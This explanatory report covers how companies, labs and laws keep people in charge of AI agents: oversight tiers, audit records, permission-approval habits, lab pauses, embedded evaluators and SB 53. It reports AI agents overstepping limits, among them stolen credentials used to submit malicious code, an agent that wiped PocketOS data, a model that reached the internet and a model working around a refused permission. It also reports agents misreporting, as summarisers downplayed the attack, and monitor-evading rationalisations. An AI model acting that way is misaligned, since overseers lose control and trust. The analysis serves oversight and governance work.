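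Teaching a model good rules can also make its cheating harder to spot. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of the cheats by copies that had first learned the rules. A related experiment suggests a possible reason. The researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the copies that had learned the rules argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. A monitor that reads such an argument may accept it.

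METR saw something similar in its own investigation. One of the July agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarized the transcript for METR did not make clear that this was malicious. When METR had another agent review the episode, that agent replied that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

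## What rules and practices keep people in charge?

When agents write more code than people can read, a company has to decide in advance which changes need a person's approval and who is responsible for the rest. Most software companies and the AI labs set these rules themselves, although the labs have faced more outside pressure since the Hugging Face incident, and a few laws now cover how the labs use their own models.

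### Matching oversight to risk

Graded oversight means giving a change more human attention the more harm it could do. The Claude Code team's risk levels are one version. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a more formal one for banks and other regulated firms, with three tiers:

- Tier 1: A person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code, then reviews the evidence and authorizes the release.
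- Tier 2: The agent writes and tests the change alone, and a person approves the release.
- Tier 3: The agent releases the change itself if it passes the tests, and automated monitoring watches for trouble.

A fixed rule assigns the tier based on whether the change affects a function that regulators want people to oversee, how directly it affects customers, whether the firm could undo it without harming them, and how sensitive the data is. Changes to functions on the regulator's list go to Tier 1. The Bank of Thailand's list, for example, includes approving loans and transfers. Other changes to anything customers use directly go to Tier 2.

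If an agent corrects a spelling mistake in an internal guide, the change is Tier 3 and needs no approval. The same correction on a page that customers see is Tier 2, because the tier depends on where the text appears, not on how harmless the edit seems. Reviewing it takes someone a minute or two, but under the same rule, a person would also review a reworded email that accidentally changes a link.

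A change to a bank's login system also goes to Tier 2, since customers use it directly. But a faulty login could let a thief make transfers, which are on the regulator's list. Kang's rule has two checks that move a change up to Tier 1, one if the change is one step away from a listed function and the other if its classification is uncertain. However, the rule runs these checks only after it has sent every customer-facing change to Tier 2. An internal change next to the transfer system can therefore get stricter oversight than a customer-facing one, even though Kang offers a proof that raising a risk never lowers the oversight. Running the two checks earlier would fix this.

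The rule works worst for code that evaluates a new AI model. Customers don't use this code and a lab can easily undo changes to it, so a change would normally go to Tier 3, which requires no human approval. Yet a fault in the code could hide faults in the model. A lab would have to add model evaluation to its own list of critical functions. The change would then go to Tier 1. Before the agent wrote anything, a researcher would decide what the test should measure and what counts as failing it.

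Kang estimates that a firm using these tiers would keep about 91 percent of the speed it gains from agents. He assumes that 70 percent of tasks are in Tier 3 and run at 98 percent of full speed, 20 percent are in Tier 2 at 85 percent, and 10 percent are in Tier 1 at 55 percent:

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.55 ≈ 0.91

These are educated guesses, and Kang has no data from a firm that has tried the system. The estimate also doesn't account for whether there are enough people to make the decisions. Suppose a team used to review 100 changes a week, once each, and agents raise the number of changes to 800. On Kang's percentages, 80 changes would need two human decisions and 160 would need one. The total of 320 decisions is far fewer than the 800 needed to review every change once, but more than three times the original 100.

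A firm can also move a type of change to a lower tier after 20 releases in a row without a problem, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5 percent and its compliance staff agree. Twenty is a small sample, because even if one release in 20 had a serious fault, the firm would have about a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 without one (0.95²⁰). A single anomaly moves the work back up immediately, which helps if somebody notices the anomaly.

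### Owners, limits and records

Many teams name an owner for each critical part of the codebase. On GitHub, a team can list these owners in a file and block any change to the code they own until one of them approves it. The list needs an owner too, or an agent could remove someone from it without an owner's approval.

Other controls limit what an agent can do even when no one is paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub's coding agent, which can save work to its own branch (a separate line of changes) but can't write directly to the main branch. A limit like this works even if the agent stops following its instructions. PocketOS had no such limit when an agent found a key to its live systems.

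Kang would also have a firm record every change, including its classification under the rule, what the agent did, and the results of tests and security scans. For the top two tiers, the record also names the person who approved the release. Each entry is linked cryptographically to the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. This protects existing entries but can't reveal actions that were never recorded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

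Records also don't establish who is responsible. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, allow only a person to sign off on a contribution, and that person must review any AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility. A company can adopt the same rule, but it has to give the person who signs enough time to read the code and the power to refuse it. Kang's separation of author and approver is weaker because it also lets one agent test what another wrote, and both could be copies of the same model.

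### How people grant permissions

Many of these controls rely on someone reading a request before approving it. Salerno and colleagues studied how well that works by interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time.

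Participants reported paying more attention when they saw a risk. Seventy-seven percent said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 56 percent said they would never let an agent have full administrative control of a machine. But the participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so actual attention may well be lower.

Other research that Salerno and colleagues cite supports this. Users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are tired or careless, because most of the requests may be harmless. An experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work is more worrying, because they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Standing rules that people wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than case-by-case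 approval did.

A recorded approval shows that someone clicked a button, but not that they understood what would happen. Auditors would find the same log entry after a careful decision and a careless one, so a company could have complete records of human approval and very little human oversight. Kang suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they change anything, which would at least identify those who approve everything within seconds.

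Refusing permission can also fail. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits. Agents should often look for another way, for instance when they can do a task without reading private files. But if a developer refuses to let an agent read a password file, the agent needs to know whether the refusal covers only that file or everything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say which they mean.

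### When the labs stop themselves

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks but didn't stop all its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some work resumed fairly quickly under new controls, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI also changed what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had responded to an alarm by advising that the test could continue. The new rule makes stopping the default, which is an improvement,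 but an hour is a long time compared with the nine seconds it took to erase PocketOS's data. Monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running it.

The data that OpenAI published on its August restrictions also show how little they changed its total use of computing power. Other models, which offset about 85 percent of Astra's 59.2 percent drop, did so by growing only 17.2 percent. Astra must therefore have been using about a quarter of the computing power OpenAI analyzed:

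| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

So the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions may still have made OpenAI safer, because they moved work away from the models it considered most dangerous. But they slowed its overall research much less than the drop in Astra's use suggests.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. The public learned this only on October 23. On October 22, METR and Redwood had published the vulnerabilities they found in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits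 Times reports that the two organizations hadn't verified this.

Delaying a product costs a company more directly. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in an August post on its alignment and security efforts that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

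Anthropic has weakened its general promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the commitment to delay has depended on Anthropic having a significant lead. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. But the new promise doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

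### Evaluators inside the labs

In each of these cases, the company itself decided when to stop and when to restart. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so they could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

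Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access before release matters. Outside testers have usually examined a model just before its public release. Such testing couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which nearly all the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about whether a company monitors all its internal agents or how it responds to alarms.

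Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's program, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16, involves four organizations with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
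- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

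OpenAI has given the evaluators less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. That could discourage employees who have something to report. OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but agrees that the access falls short of the pledge.

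Evaluators might not be an effective check even with full access. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

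The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority. But it can publish its findings, and its reports on Opus 4.6 and the July incident contradicted the companies on important points. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI denies Apollo access to something important, Apollo can at least say so publicly, though it may not be able to say what was withheld.

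### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

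The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most faulty code causes far less harm than that. The company must explain in its published framework how it uses outside assessors, but the act doesn't require an independent audit.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the California law closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

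The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on human oversight. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. These rules don't apply yet, and coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Even when an agent writes code for a listed system, the oversight rules cover how people supervise the finished system in use and don't require anyone to read its source code.

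The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for independent evaluators. These duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that a lab used only for its own research might fall outside them.

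None of these three laws requires a person to read code. SB 53 could come closest, though indirectly, because it requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. One such framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, already has sections on loss of control, incident response and who is responsible for managing risk. If a company promised in its framework that a person would read every change to its safety tests, breaking that promise could break the law. But the company could drop the promise, as long as it published the new version with a justification.

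The Bank of Thailand requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI for functions such as approving loans. Kang argues that the same requirement should apply when an AI agent writes the code that approves loans, but no regulator has confirmed his reading.

Engineers could meet a legal duty to read code by skimming it. The ten engineers in the earlier example could comply by spending 4.5 seconds on each line. A duty to show that reviewers can find planted faults would be harder to meet without reading carefully.

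Courts may also shape the rules after something goes wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

### Public reporting and a verifiable pause

The labs themselves have called for some stronger rules. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Each company now chooses what to measure. Anthropic rates how much of its research Claude leads, while OpenAI counts agents' working hours and successful tasks, so nobody can compare their figures. A common standard would also make it harder for a company to stop publishing a number when it became alarming.

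Cost is probably the weakest objection. The leading labs already collect much of this data, and a law could exempt small companies. Secrecy is a more serious problem. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details of its computing power and training. It proposes to show such material to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions. The public would then have to trust conclusions it can't check, as happened in November, when Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

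Reports could also make competition worse, because a lab would have a reason to hurry if it learned that a rival's research had become twice as fast. But labs already advertise such gains when they want to attract investors, so voluntary reporting doesn't keep the figures from rivals and mostly lets companies choose which ones to release.

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause, and in June it set out what that would take. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

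Anthropic acknowledges that a company can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that whoever secretly keeps training during a pause could take the lead. The treaty that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that rivals can verify an agreement, but such verification systems took decades to build. Without one for AI, promises to stop if everyone else stops may never take effect. Every lab could prefer a pause and still keep going because it can't tell whether the others have stopped.

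OpenAI's August data show how hard it could be to verify a pause. An inspector who could see only the total computing power in use would have seen it drop by about 2 percent when OpenAI restricted Astra. The inspector would also need to know which models the chips were training or running, which is some of a lab's most closely guarded information.

A lab can pause alone without any of this. Anthropic argues that doing so would achieve much less, because it would change which company is ahead without giving society time to decide what to do. That is a good reason not to rely on one company to slow down the industry, but a
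 weak argument against pausing to repair a known fault. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading lab can do that without waiting for its rivals.

An agreed pause would also need a measurable trigger. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of progress, is an obvious candidate, but METR's November estimate was too uncertain to settle a dispute over whether the company had reached it.
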